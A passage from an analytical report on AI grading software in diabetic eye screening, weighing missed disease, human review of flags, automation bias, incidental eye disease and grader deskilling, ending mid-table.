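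| Adviser | The human grader, if the software's all-clear does not sway them | At least as many as with a second reader |

The range of possible misses with a second reader is wide because nobody has published how many of EyeArt's 12 misses were also among the primary graders' 32. If the errors were independent, there would be almost no overlap. If the software missed only images that the graders also missed, both would miss the disease in all 12 patients.

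Triage with a weaker product would do worse than the present system. After the 10% sample, triage with Retmarker would still miss about 41 R3 patients, and triage with OphtAI about 75. Either product could still be useful as a second reader, because a patient would be missed only if a human grader also missed the disease.

In the table, autonomous grading looks almost as safe as triage because triage's 10% sample catches only about one of the 12 patients. The sample would be more useful for detecting a faulty update or a badly chosen threshold. A clinic with no human readers has no routine way to notice that its software has started missing more disease.

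### What would settle the question

The cheapest useful study would deal with the bias in the human grades. In North East London, EyeArt flagged about 35,000 visits that had a final grade of R0M0. Experts could reread those images and a random sample of the images that both the software and the human graders called normal, without knowing the software's result or the human grade. The flagged images would show how often the software found disease that people missed, and the random sample would show how often both missed it. With both figures, researchers could estimate true miss rates for software and people on the same patients.

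That study would still use old photographs. Measuring the effect on a working service would take the kind of trial that Macdonald and colleagues favour. Researchers could randomise patients or whole screening centres, or run a stepped-wedge trial, in which centres switch to the software one after another in random order.

Such a trial would have to be very large to compare how often graders and software miss R3. If primary graders miss 1.6% of R3 cases and the software misses 0.6%, as the North East London figures suggest, a trial that randomised individual patients would need about 1,700 people with R3 in each arm for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. At the rates of R3 in the two English studies, each arm would need between 170,000 and 300,000 visits, and more if the trial randomised centres. England has enough patients, but a trial of that size would amount to introducing the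 software nationally in stages. Macdonald and colleagues recommend planning it that way, so that a successful trial could lead directly into wider use.

The trial would also need a way to find patients whose disease everyone had missed. It could link screening records to hospital records and count patients who needed treatment for retinopathy before their next screening appointment, much as breast-screening trials count cancers that appear between mammograms. Counting referrals isn't enough, because a pathway that misses more disease also refers fewer people. Follow-up would have to last at least two years, and preferably four, to include patients whom the software clears twice.

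## Human review of flagged patients

Reviewers can remove most of the software's false alarms, and supporters of triage say they can do so at little cost. Much less is known about how often reviewers would also dismiss patients who have disease, or whether they would grade differently if they knew that software had chosen the images.

### How many flags are correct

The predictive value of a flag is the share of flagged patients who have the disease. In North East London, Rudnicka and colleagues found that the predictive value for referable disease ranged from 16.9% for NEC's product to 47.0% for MONA, with EyeArt at 26.1%. These figures exclude patients whose images human graders found ungradable. Nearly three in four patients EyeArt flagged therefore had no referable disease. About half of those had background retinopathy, which the software was set to detect, and the rest had no retinopathy.

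Sending all flagged patients to hospital would be unworkable. In every 100,000 visits with readable photographs, EyeArt would flag about 47,000 patients, of whom roughly 12,300 would have referable disease. Even some of those 12,300 now go to surveillance clinics instead of hospital.

Nobody proposes using this threshold without human review, so the figures shouldn't count against autonomous products, which use a higher threshold. IDx-DR had a specificity of 90.7% in its pivotal trial. *Comparison of Validity and Reliability of Manual Consensus Grading vs. Automated AI*, a pilot study in Oslo, found that EyeArt had a sensitivity of 89.7% and a specificity of 83.0% for referable disease.

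The table applies published accuracy figures to two populations. In one, 12.5% of patients have referable disease, as in the recent North East London data. In the other, 4.8% do, as in the earlier study of three English programmes.

| Who flags the patient | Flags that are correct if 12.5% have disease | Flags that are correct if 4.8% have disease |
|---|---|---|
| NEC, triage setting | 17% | 7% |
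| EyeArt, triage setting | 26% | 11% |
| MONA, triage setting | 47% | 24% |
| EyeArt, referable disease, Oslo | 43% | 21% |
| IDx-DR, pivotal trial | 57% | 32% |
| Human grader at the English minimum (85% sensitivity, 80% specificity) | 38% | 18% |

The IDx-DR row is approximate, because its "more than mild" category includes some patients whom English graders would call R1. Even so, a higher threshold clearly makes flags more reliable, but many patients still get an appointment they don't need. The human row shows that the English pathway already depends on later graders to remove false alarms, although most primary graders probably do better than the minimum.

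Predictive value falls quickly when disease is rare. Kanagasingam, Xiao and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence–Based Grading of Diabetic Retinopathy in Primary Care*, tested software on 193 Australian patients. It flagged 17, of whom only two had disease that needed referral, a predictive value of 12%. The software's specificity was about 92%, higher than that of many products in current use, but its predictive value was low because only one patient in a hundred had the disease.

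### Diseased patients whom a reviewer dismisses

If a patient is referred only when both the software and a reviewer find disease, the combined sensitivity is the software's sensitivity multiplied by the reviewer's sensitivity among flagged patients. EyeArt's sensitivity was 98.2%, so if a reviewer recognised 96% of the diseased patients it flagged, the combined sensitivity would be 0.982 × 0.96 = 0.943, or 94.3%.

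The assumed 96% is reasonable for an experienced secondary grader. Primary graders in North East London recognised 92.1% to 95.7% of referable disease, depending on the patients' age, according to the UK National Screening Committee's reviewers.

Out of 1,000 patients with referable disease, the software misses 18 and the reviewer dismisses another 39. With software this sensitive, the reviewer accounts for most of the missed cases, so slightly better software would make little difference.

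The formula requires the reviewer's sensitivity among flagged patients, which may differ from their sensitivity overall. Suppose the reviewer would miss 40 of the 1,000 patients if they read all the images. If those 40 include the 18 that the software misses, the combined sensitivity is 96.0%. If the two groups don't overlap, the pair miss 58 patients and it is 94.2%. Shared errors reduce the benefit of adding a second reader, but here they mean fewer additional misses, because the reviewer never sees the patients the software has cleared.

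In return, the reviewer removes many false alarms. If they wrongly confirmed 5% of the flagged patients who have no referable disease, they would remove about 33,000 false alarms in 100,000 readable visits at the North East London rate of disease. They would also dismiss about 490 patients with disease, or one for every 67 false alarms removed. Most of these 490 patients would probably have mild maculopathy. Review would raise the share of flags that are correct from 26% to 87%.

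The loss depends heavily on whether one person can overrule the software. Three versions of triage, all using EyeArt and graders with 96% sensitivity whose errors are independent, give quite different results:

- If one secondary grader replaces the primary grader's check and can return a flagged patient to routine recall alone, the pathway finds 943 of the 1,000 patients.
- If an arbitration grader settles every disagreement between the software and the secondary grader, it finds about 980. That would mean more than 33,000 arbitration readings per 100,000 visits.
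- If the software is a filter, with primary, secondary and arbitration graders following the present rules, it finds about 977. This assumes that the primary grader always notices at least some retinopathy, so the real figure would be a little lower.

A service that prefers replacement to the filter could at least have another grader check a sample of the flags that secondary graders overrule. The existing 10% sample covers patients graded normal by the first reader, so it would not detect secondary graders who dismiss flags too readily.

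### How the software could change its reviewers

These calculations treat the reviewer's accuracy as fixed. In practice, a flag could pull it either way.

Anchoring would make reviewers more likely to agree that a flagged patient has disease, so they would confirm more true cases but also more false alarms. Macdonald and colleagues warn that low specificity in the software could lower the secondary graders' specificity too, and that even small losses of specificity can lengthen hospital waiting lists. If reviewers confirmed 10% of false alarms instead of 5%, about 1,700 more patients per 100,000 visits would go forward for referral, an increase of 13%. The referral outcome grader might stop some of these referrals.

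Distrust would have the opposite effect, because a reviewer who finds that three in four flags are wrong may start to dismiss them quickly. In Navarre, the GP who read the most images followed fewer than a quarter of the software's referral proposals. If reviewers' sensitivity fell by only two percentage points, they would miss about 245 additional patients with referable disease per 100,000 visits, slightly more than EyeArt itself misses.

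The mix of patients in the queue would also change. About 30% of the image sets that secondary graders now read in North East London show referable disease. That share would fall to about 22% if EyeArt replaced the primary grader, and to about 16% if NEC's product did. Graders may look less carefully when disease is less common. Under the filter, the share in the primary graders' queue would instead rise from 12% to about 22%. The healthy eyes left in that queue would also be harder to grade than average, since the software would have removed many of the obviously normal ones.

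### Experiments on automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a computer's recommendation despite evidence against it. The most relevant retinal experiment is in *Using a deep learning algorithm and integrated gradient explanation to assist grading* (Taly, Joseph and colleagues, 2019). Nine ophthalmologists graded 1,804 images for the severity of retinopathy without help, with the software's predicted grades, or with those grades and a heatmap showing which parts of the image had influenced the prediction.

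According to a summary by Ophthalmology 360, the ophthalmologists' sensitivity for moderate or worse retinopathy was 79% without help, 88% with the grades, and 89% with both the grades and the heatmap. Specificity stayed high in all three conditions. But the heatmap made them less accurate on eyes without retinopathy, perhaps because a highlighted area looks suspicious even when it is healthy.

This is mostly encouraging for a service using triage. Reviewers who can see the software's result may recognise more than the 96% of disease assumed above. But the heatmap result is a concern, because more than a third of the gradable patients EyeArt flagged had no retinopathy. The experiment's readers also saw a mixture of images, not a queue selected by software, so it couldn't test whether they would lose trust after weeks of false alarms.

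Experiments in other fields have found larger effects. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI affects clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms. The first ten AI suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced readers.

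The radiologists believed they were using a new AI product, but the researchers had made up the suggestions. The experiment shows how far people can follow bad advice from a source they trust. Graders in a triage queue would have less reason to trust each flag, since they would soon learn that most flagged patients don't need referral. I expect less anchoring and more distrust than in the mammography experiment.

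In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), an online experiment, AI suggestions measurably anchored the judgments of trained pathology experts. Participants relied on the suggestions more under time pressure, and more experienced participants relied on them less. This is a reason to have secondary graders do the review, but also a reason not to give them a much longer queue, as full replacement with the most sensitive products would.

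### Reviewers in working services

In the Thai test where retina specialists read the images after the software had graded them, no comparison group of specialists worked without the software. The test therefore can't show whether the software changed the specialists' decisions.

Human reviewers can also grade some images that the software rejects, sparing patients another appointment. *If I Had All the Time in the World* (Bach, Nørgaard and colleagues, 2023) describes earlier fieldwork in Thai clinics by Beede and colleagues, who found that the software rejected some images as blurry although clinic staff could still interpret them.

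Bach and colleagues studied ophthalmologists at Aalborg University Hospital in Denmark, which has used retinopathy software since 2018. The hospital photographs patients during a day of diabetes checks, and an ophthalmologist, using the software's annotations, finishes each assessment within an hour of receiving the images. The ophthalmologists recognised the danger of anchoring but disagreed over whether measures against it would make them more accurate, partly because they relied on the software to different degrees.

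The study used interviews and observation, so it can't establish how often anchoring caused an error. Only six ophthalmologists assessed the proposed measures, but the study does show that a remedy has to fit into a busy day, because the participants worried about anything that would slow them down.

### Hiding the software's result

The simplest remedy is to hide the software's result from reviewers, as England already hides the primary grade from secondary graders. Macdonald and colleagues suggest that this masking might not affect graders' performance.

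But with EyeArt and a 10% sample of cleared patients, about 90% of the image sets in the queue would be flagged, and reviewers would know it. To bring that down to half, people would have to read nearly all the cleared images too, which would eliminate the labour saving. Masking can still hide the software's score, its suggested grade and any marks on the image, which probably influence reviewers more than the flag alone.

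If everything is hidden, the reviewer loses the help that raised sensitivity in the experiment by Taly and colleagues. As a compromise, reviewers could record a provisional grade, then see the software's result and look again. Bach and colleagues cite a study by Fogliato and colleagues of 19 radiologists reading X-rays. Those who gave a provisional answer first were less likely to agree with the AI than those who saw its result from the start, and they took no longer. The lower agreement suggests that the order of steps affects anchoring, but it doesn't show that giving a provisional answer first improves accuracy.

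Bach and colleagues also tried asking ophthalmologists to justify a decision or consider the opposite one. English graders already do something like justifying their decisions when they tick each feature they find on a form. This may make them less likely to confirm a false alarm, because they would have to record a haemorrhage or some other sign of disease. It does less to stop a reviewer who distrusts the AI from dismissing a flag too quickly, because that only requires leaving the boxes empty.

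### Why review was cheapest in Singapore

The best-known economic argument for keeping a reviewer comes from Xie, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial intelligence for teleophthalmology-based diabetic retinopathy screening in a national programme*. They modelled what two forms of automation would have cost, using the cost of screening 39,006 patients in Singapore in 2015.

| Design | Cost per patient per year |
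|---|---|
| Human grading | US$77 |
| Software alone | US$66 |
| Software, with people checking flagged patients | US$62 |

Muoio reports in *AI-augmented diabetic retinopathy screening programs cheaper than human grading* that human grading took roughly two minutes per case. Keeping a reviewer cut grading costs by 74%, less than full automation did. But software alone produced more false alarms, and the resulting specialist visits cost more than the reviewers' wages.

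The prices are more than a decade old and the result depends on Singapore's wages, but the reasoning is less dated. With EyeArt's triage setting and a reviewer who removes 95% of false alarms, 100 readings would prevent about 70 unnecessary appointments, so review would save money if each reading cost less than about 70% of the price of an appointment. With IDx-DR's accuracy and the same rate of disease, 100 readings would prevent about 41 appointments, which lowers the limit to about 41%. Few services with graders available are likely to pay that much for a reading that takes two minutes.

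Wang, Liu and colleagues (2024) point out in *Economic evaluation for medical artificial intelligence* that more sensitive software may raise medical costs. Human review limits that rise by removing most of the extra false alarms.

Xie and colleagues used a cost-minimisation analysis, which compares costs and assumes the designs are equally good for patients. It leaves out diseased patients whom reviewers dismiss and patients who fail to attend because they had to wait for a result. Those omissions could matter more than a four-dollar difference in Rwanda and Tanzania, where quick results came with better attendance.

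### The missing comparison of whole pathways

The UK National Screening Committee's 2026 review found no study that compared a whole grading pathway with and without software replacing the primary grader. The Scottish study came closest, but it had no all-human pathway for comparison. The reviewers also excluded estimates of workload savings that researchers had calculated from accuracy figures without observing graders. The calculations above have the same weakness.

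The reviewers doubt that a trial could detect a difference in sight loss, because the present programme misses little serious disease and retinopathy progresses slowly. They consider a comparison of accuracy a reasonable compromise. To test the claim about human review, such a trial would have to measure:

- The accuracy of the final grade in both pathways, judged by experts who don't know which pathway produced it. They would need to read some of the cleared images as well as the flagged ones.
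- Reviewers' own sensitivity and specificity, separately for flagged patients and for the sample of cleared ones, and whether either changes over several months.
- Referrals to hospital, and how many of those patients turn out to need treatment.
- Graders' time, the number of arbitrations and the wait for results.

Researchers could also hide the software's result from a randomly chosen half of the reviewers, which would measure anchoring directly.

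Reviewers' sensitivity would be far easier to measure than missed R3. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in sensitivity from 96% to 94%, a trial would need about 1,900 flagged patients with referable disease in each arm. At the rates in the two English studies, that means between 16,000 and 40,000 visits per arm. The real number would be higher, because one grader reads many patients and may make the same mistake repeatedly. For the same reason, the trial would also need many graders, and North East London has only 40.

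## Eye disease not caused by diabetes

Photographs taken to screen for diabetic retinopathy also show the optic disc, the macula and the main blood vessels, so graders often notice signs of other eye diseases. Under triage or autonomous grading, software would clear many of these photographs without a person looking at them. The software may flag an eye with another disease if the damage resembles retinopathy, but otherwise it will probably clear the eye.

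### What graders find

Age-related macular degeneration damages the centre of the retina. An early sign is drusen, pale deposits under the retina that many older people have. In the wet form, new blood vessels grow under the macula and leak, and patients can lose their central vision unless treatment starts quickly.

Glaucoma slowly destroys the optic nerve. It may show in a photograph as a large "cup", the pale hollow in the middle of the optic disc. The early stages cause no symptoms, and about half of people with glaucoma don't know they have it, according to *Diagnostic Accuracy of Nonmydriatic Fundus Photography for the Detection of Glaucoma*.

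In a retinal vein occlusion, a blocked vein causes bleeding across part or all of the retina. Graders also see rarer signs that may need urgent attention. A swollen optic disc can mean raised pressure inside the skull, and an embolus (a fragment stuck in a retinal artery) can signal a risk of stroke. A dark patch is usually a naevus, which is similar to a mole, but occasionally it is a melanoma, a cancer that can spread and be fatal.

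*Implementation and sustainment of a statewide telemedicine diabetic retinopathy screening network* (Bastos de Carvalho, Ware and colleagues, 2020) describes 22 clinics in Kentucky that serve patients with little access to care. Retina specialists read the clinics' photographs remotely. Of 10,540 examinations with adequate images, 11.5% showed findings not specific to diabetes. The specialists referred 808 patients for such findings and 1,604 for diabetic disease.

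The table compares Kentucky with a mobile service in France (*Mobile Telemedicine Screening for Diabetic Retinopathy Using Nonmydriatic Fundus Photographs in Burgundy*) and with first screening visits in New Zealand (Ramachandran, Schmiedel and colleagues, 2021, *Evaluation of the prevalence of non-diabetic eye disease detected at first screen*).

| Finding | Kentucky (10,540 examinations) | Burgundy (10,220 patients) | Auckland (22,771 patients) |
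|---|---|---|---|
| Macular degeneration | 5.0% (suspected) | 3.4% (late stage) | 2.9% (wet form) |
| Signs of glaucoma | 2.5% | 4.1% (any abnormality of the optic disc) | 1.7% |
| Blocked vessels | 0.6% | 0.2% (central vein only) | 1.3% (veins only) |

How often graders find these diseases depends heavily on age. In Auckland, they found wet macular degeneration in 0.5% of patients under 55 and 16.2% of those over 75. Urgent findings are harder to count because they are rare and definitions vary. *Findings from a Statewide Teleretina Diabetic Retinopathy Screening Program in Arkansas* reports a swollen optic nerve in 17 of only 645 patients, a rate that seems too high to apply elsewhere.

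The rates also depend on whether a programme asks its graders to look for non-diabetic disease. Ireland has an official referral route for selected non-diabetic diseases. In *Irish National Diabetic RetinaScreen Programme*, Pandey, Morgan and colleagues report that referrals for these diseases rose from 0.4% of patients in the first round of screening to 3.2% in the fifth, between 2013 and 2018. The diseases can't have become eight times as common in that time, so graders were probably recording and referring more of what they saw. By the fifth round, 3,402 of the 7,871 referrals (43%) were for something other than diabetic disease, including 370 urgent referrals for suspected wet macular degeneration.

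*Incidence of sight-threatening diabetic retinopathy in an established urban screening programme* (Cheyne, Burgess and colleagues, 2021) covers 133,366 screening visits in Liverpool, England, between 2006 and 2017. Graders found other significant eye disease at 1,389 visits, or 1.0%. The true rate is probably higher, because each visit was counted under only one heading, and those with referable retinopathy or ungradable images as well may have been counted under that heading instead. Even so, in the eight years to March 2014, graders recorded other eye disease at 873 visits and R3 at only 142.

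### What becomes of the referrals

Many of these referrals turn out to be false alarms, especially for glaucoma. In *Smartphone-Assisted Glaucoma Screening in Patients With Type 2 Diabetes*, a pilot study of 395 patients, researchers suspected glaucoma from the photographs of 39 patients and confirmed it in eight. They used a low threshold, suspecting glaucoma if the cup was at least half as tall as the disc. Graders in Auckland required the cup to be at least 0.7 of the disc, unless there were other signs, and suspected glaucoma in far fewer patients.

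Even with a stricter threshold, glaucoma is difficult to diagnose from a single photograph. The photograph shows the appearance of the optic nerve, but doctors also rely on eye pressure, the field of vision and other tests. Ramachandran and colleagues recommend adding macular degeneration to diabetic eye screening, but conclude that referring patients for suspected glaucoma is not justified.

In England, it is hard to trace what happens to patients referred for other eye diseases. Liverpool sent such patients to hospital for examination, but Cheyne and colleagues report the results only for retinopathy. NHS England's guidance on hospital referrals doesn't require screening services to check that a patient referred for another eye disease has an appointment, so a service may never learn whether its grader was right. An audit could follow the method used in Slovenia by Podnar, Albreht and Cvenkel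 (2023) in *Relative Importance of Glaucoma-Referral Indicators in Retinal Images*. They invited screening patients with signs of glaucoma for an eye examination, along with a random selection of patients without such signs. Examining both groups makes it possible to estimate missed cases as well as false alarms.

### Why retinopathy software treats these eyes unevenly

Software for grading retinopathy is trained to detect haemorrhages, exudate, abnormal vessels and other signs of diabetic damage. A vein occlusion produces some of the same signs, so the software is likely to flag it. Human graders can also mistake an occlusion for diabetic retinopathy. England's *NHS Diabetic Eye Screening Programme grading definitions for referable disease* warns that vessels left by an old occlusion can look like pre-proliferative retinopathy.

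A cupped optic disc, which can indicate glaucoma, has none of the signs of diabetic retinopathy. If the training images included patients with glaucoma but no retinopathy, those images would have been labelled "no retinopathy", and the software would have learned to treat such eyes as normal. It may miss a naevus for the same reason. It probably flags some cases of macular degeneration, because the wet form bleeds and leaks, and drusen sometimes resemble exudate.

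*A multi-centre prospective evaluation of THEIA™ to detect diabetic retinopathy (DR)* (Vaghefi, Yang and colleagues, 2022) gives a little direct evidence. It tested THEIA, software developed for New Zealand's screening programme, on the images of 900 patients whom three specialists had also graded. Some of the researchers work for Toku Eyes, which makes THEIA. The specialists noted three vein occlusions, and THEIA flagged all three patients as having referable disease, although it could not identify the cause.

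Three cases are far too few to rely on. A product that caught only 30% of vein occlusions would still catch all three about one time in 37. Vaghefi and colleagues explain all 11 of THEIA's false alarms, and none was a vein occlusion, so the specialists' final grades for these three patients must also have been "referable". The study therefore doesn't show what THEIA would do with an occlusion that specialists did not grade as referable diabetic disease.

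Drusen caused seven of the 11 false alarms, so software can flag early macular degeneration by mistake, but this doesn't happen often. At the Auckland rate, about 115 of the 657 patients without referable disease would have had drusen, and THEIA cleared nearly all of them. A lower threshold, set to flag any retinopathy, would probably flag more patients with drusen.

The specialists reported no other sight-threatening disease among the 900 patients. At Auckland's rates, about 26 would be expected to have wet macular degeneration and 15 to have suspected glaucoma. Some may already have been under hospital care, or the specialists may not have looked for these diseases systematically. The study can't show how THEIA handles these diseases.

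Macdonald and colleagues point out that grading software did not miss serious macular conditions in the 2016 health technology assessment. This is plausible for wet macular degeneration, which often causes visible bleeding. The disease also lowers a patient's letter-chart score, so the 6/12 safeguard would catch some of the cases the software cleared. The finding offers no reassurance about glaucoma, which isn't a macular condition and usually spares central vision until late.

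Flagging an image for the wrong reason does little harm if a person then reads the image, but the error matters more under autonomous grading. In Ireland, a patient with suspected wet macular degeneration sees an ophthalmologist within two to four weeks, while one with diabetic maculopathy may wait 13 to 18 weeks. Software that mistook macular degeneration for diabetic maculopathy could put the patient in the slower queue.

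### Whether these findings should count

Macdonald and colleagues argue that a possible loss of incidental findings is no reason to reject the software. They write that the programme exists to detect diabetic eye disease and that patients are also told to have routine eye checks. On its webpage for people invited to screening, the government says that the test "does not look for other eye conditions" (March 2025 version, recorded by the change-tracking site govdiff, 2025). The UK National Screening Committee's 2026 review has the same focus, as all three of its questions concern diabetic eye disease.

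The English pathway provides for eye disease not caused by diabetes. The official flowchart, *Diabetic eye screening (DES)*, has a separate branch for "referable non-DR". NHS England's *Diabetic Eye Screening pathway overviews* directs "other pathology" to a local route or back to the GP. According to *Diabetic eye screening surveillance pathways*, services should have a written procedure for such referrals, and the patient stays on the screening register in the meantime.

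These positions are compatible, because a programme can decline to search for glaucoma and still act when a grader happens to see it, whatever its legal duty. The disagreement is over whether a benefit the programme never promised should count when someone proposes to remove it.

There is a good argument for leaving out eye disease not caused by diabetes. Screening for a disease needs a reliable test and an effective treatment, and services have to be able to cope with the referrals. Photographs are a poor test for glaucoma, and a programme that had to keep detecting every incidental finding could never stop using people to read normal images, however accurate the software became. But wet macular degeneration is visible, urgent and treatable, so I think the case for counting it is much stronger than the case for counting suspected glaucoma or a harmless naevus.

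### How many people have other eye checks

The committee's position depends on patients having routine eye checks, but Macdonald and colleagues don't say how many do. The College of Optometrists, in *Examining patients with diabetes mellitus*, tells optometrists to recall patients who are in the NHS screening programme as often as they recall people without diabetes. English eye care therefore relies on patients attending two services, one for diabetic damage and one for everything else.

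In Liverpool, graders found other eye disease at 2.4% of first recorded visits and 0.8% of later ones. The difference suggests that many patients arrived with disease that routine checks had not dealt with, although some may have known about it already. First visits also include people who have only just learned they have diabetes. Graders continue to find disease in people who come regularly, but the later rate doesn't show whether an optometrist would have found it soon afterwards.

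Figures from elsewhere are discouraging, though none transfers directly to England:

- In six of the Kentucky clinics, only 29.9% of patients with diabetes had a recorded retinopathy screening in the year before the network began.
- At a South African hospital in 2014, 4.5% of patients with diabetes had had their vision checked in the past year, as Cairncross, Steinberg and Labuschagne (2017), in *Prevalence of eye pathology in a group of diabetic patients*, found.
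- In a campaign with portable cameras, described in *Applicability of portable retinal cameras and telemedicine as facilitating tools*, 40.5% of patients were having their first retinal examination.

In places like these, telling patients to also have a routine check does little to protect them. England could find out how well its own advice works by asking each patient at the screening appointment when they last had a sight test. If most had had one within the past two years, the committee's argument would be much stronger.

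### Who would lose under each design

The Liverpool and North East London figures together allow a rough estimate of how many cases of other eye disease triage would miss. This assumes that 1,000 of every 100,000 patients have other eye disease that a grader would refer, and that the software clears them at the same rate as other patients without referable diabetic disease. EyeArt cleared about 60% of patients without referable diabetic disease overall, and 44% of those aged 75 and over. After the 10% quality-assurance sample, triage would miss the other eye disease in between 400 and 540 of the 1,000.

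That is more than the about 220 patients per 100,000 whose referable diabetic disease EyeArt missed in the same study. The comparison overstates the harm, because many of the 400 to 540 would have only suspected glaucoma or another finding that turned out not to matter, and the software would flag some of them because their disease resembles retinopathy. But an evaluation that counts only diabetic disease would leave out this group, which may be the larger of the two.

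The loss is the same for both forms of triage. People still read the photographs that the software cannot grade, which matters because other eye disease often makes photographs unclear. Pandey and colleagues' figures imply that roughly half of Ireland's routine referrals for non-diabetic disease followed a slit-lamp examination, the usual next step when a photograph is too poor to grade.

Under autonomous grading, software with the specificity IDx-DR reached in its pivotal trial would clear about 900 of the 1,000 patients with other disease. These patients would be no worse off than with no screening at all, but if the software replaced human readers, as it could in a network like Kentucky's, they would lose what may be their only chance of having the disease noticed.

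A human still reads every patient's images if software is a second reader, an adviser or a safety check. The service would still need to handle signs of other eye disease separately from disagreements about retinopathy. Otherwise, an arbitration grader who agreed with the software that a patient had no retinopathy might close the case and overlook the first grader's note about the optic disc. When the software is an adviser, a finding of no retinopathy could also lead a grader to look less carefully at the rest of the image.

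A service using triage could reduce the loss by having people read the photographs of everyone aged 75 and over. In Liverpool, fewer than a quarter of patients were in this age group, and in North East London EyeArt already flagged more than half of the group. The rule would therefore add at most about 11,000 readings per 100,000 visits. It would protect the patients most likely to have wet macular degeneration and also catch diabetic disease that the software missed in older patients.

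### Software that looks for several diseases

Another answer is to have the software look for other diseases too, but each additional disease brings its own false alarms. If a product checked for five more conditions with a specificity of 98% for each, and its errors were independent, it would clear only 0.98⁵, or about 90%, of the patients who had none of them. At 95% for each, it would clear 77%.

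Under triage, the additional checks could still be worthwhile. By the more pessimistic estimate above, about 600 of the 51,500 patients EyeArt cleared in every 100,000 might have other eye disease. If the checks found 80% of them, human graders would have to read about 11 image sets for each patient found if each check had 98% specificity, and about 25 at 95%. Both figures are well below the 90 or so readings needed to find each additional case of referable diabetic disease with EyeArt under the letter-chart rule. Without human review, the same checks would send nearly 4,900 people to hospital unnecessarily at 98% specificity, and 11,500 at 95%.

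Human review helps only if the reviewer can tell which flags are wrong. Even with software help, the four doctors in *AI-Augmented Fundus Disease Screening by Non-Ophthalmologist Physicians* got about one in three readings wrong across several retinal diseases. Graders in England are experts in retinopathy, but a service would have to test whether they can judge a suspicious optic disc equally well.

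Naevi appeared in 2.8% of patients in Burgundy. The annual risk that a naevus becomes a melanoma is about 1 in 8,845, according to *Single-Shot Ultra-Widefield Polarization-Diversity Optical Coherence Tomography for Assessing Retinal and Choroidal Pathologies*. At those rates, 2,800 of every 100,000 patients would have a naevus, and one naevus among them would turn malignant about every three years. Software that referred every naevus would overwhelm eye clinics, so it has to distinguish the dangerous ones. *Challenges for Opticians in Evaluating Small Pigmented Choroidal Lesions* (2025) considers a program called MelAInoma for this purpose. Even small melanomas can spread, so wrongly clearing one is especially serious.

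A product that detects several diseases would also score poorly under the current English criteria. The 2026 review judges software only on diabetic eye disease, so a correct flag for macular degeneration in a patient without retinopathy would count as a false alarm. Before comparing such products, the committee would have to decide which other diseases it wants the programme to find. Wet macular degeneration is the obvious first candidate. An in-service evaluation of ordinary grading software could already measure how many cases the current graders find and how many the software would clear.

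## Graders' skills and the workforce

Triage depends on people to remove the software's false alarms and to check a sample of the patients it clears. Critics worry that graders who work after software will get worse at both. The usual word for this is deskilling, but it covers four separate problems:

- Lost practice: graders who read fewer images, or a narrower range of them, become less accurate.
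- Lost training: new graders no longer see the easy images from which they learn what a healthy retina looks like.
- Reduced attention: graders keep their ability but look less carefully because software has already read the images.
- Lost capacity: a programme that has let its graders go can't read its own images if the software fails or has to be withdrawn.

No published study appears to have measured loss of skill in retinal graders. *Augmentation or erosion?* searched for direct evidence of deskilling among clinicians who use AI and found one study, on colonoscopy. The UK National Screening Committee's reviewers found no robust trial or large prospective study of how grading software affects health professionals.

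### How the mix of images changes

The table uses EyeArt's results in North East London and a 10% quality-assurance sample. Both forms of triage leave the same images for people to read, so the last column applies to primary graders under the filter and to secondary graders under replacement.

| Final grade | Primary grader today | Secondary grader today | First person to read after EyeArt |
|---|---|---|---|
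| R0M0 | 65% | 16% | 41% |
| R1M0 | 20% | 48% | 32% |
| Referable disease | 12% | 30% | 22% |
| Ungradable | 3% | 7% | 5% |

Under the filter, primary graders see fewer healthy eyes, and the ones they do see are less typical. They might become worse at recognising normal variation and start to mistake harmless reflections for disease. Secondary graders would then have more false alarms to remove. But the higher share of referable disease should give primary graders more practice at recognising it.

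However, with or without the filter, primary graders in a service with 100,000 visits a year would read about 12,000 image sets showing referable disease. North East London has roughly that many visits and 40 graders, so each would read about 300 of these sets. If the service cut its staff to 25 graders, in line with the fall in total readings, each would read about 480. Graders would therefore get more practice with disease only if there were fewer of them, which would make the service more vulnerable when the software fails.

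Under replacement, the secondary graders' share of healthy eyes rises from 16% to 41%. This would give them more of the practice they would need with normal variation.

### The Polish colonoscopy study

The study that *Augmentation or erosion?* found is *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025). Doctors use colonoscopy, a camera examination of the large bowel, partly to find adenomas, which are growths that can turn into cancer. In late 2021, four Polish centres introduced software that marks suspected growths on the doctor's screen, and used it on some days but not others. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the software's introduction and the three months after.

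The share of examinations in which doctors found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) to 22.4% (145 of 648), a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The effect remained after adjusting for the patients' age and sex. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged almost 28 years of experience.

There are several reasons for caution:

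- Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of examinations, with and without AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. Both the patients and the pace of work may have changed.
- With the software on, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations, which is also below the 28.4% they managed before they had it. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that earlier trials exaggerated the benefit of AI because doctors in the comparison groups had become worse. But if the new patients simply had fewer adenomas, both rates would have fallen anyway.
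- The two centres with the highest detection rates beforehand had the largest falls, as would happen if their earlier rates had been high partly by chance.
- The average number of advanced adenomas per examination, the kind that matters most, did not change.

In a letter titled *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) dispute the interpretation of Budzyń and colleagues' study more than its figures. They describe "skill reallocation", in which people practise a task less once a tool does it reliably and turn their attention to other tasks. They argue that this becomes unsafe only if institutions fail to maintain the skills they need when the tool is absent or wrong. In a reply printed with the letter, Budzyń and colleagues call their own work hypothesis-generating.

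A later Norwegian trial found no such loss. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, and finally without it again. The trial counted the examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
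|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
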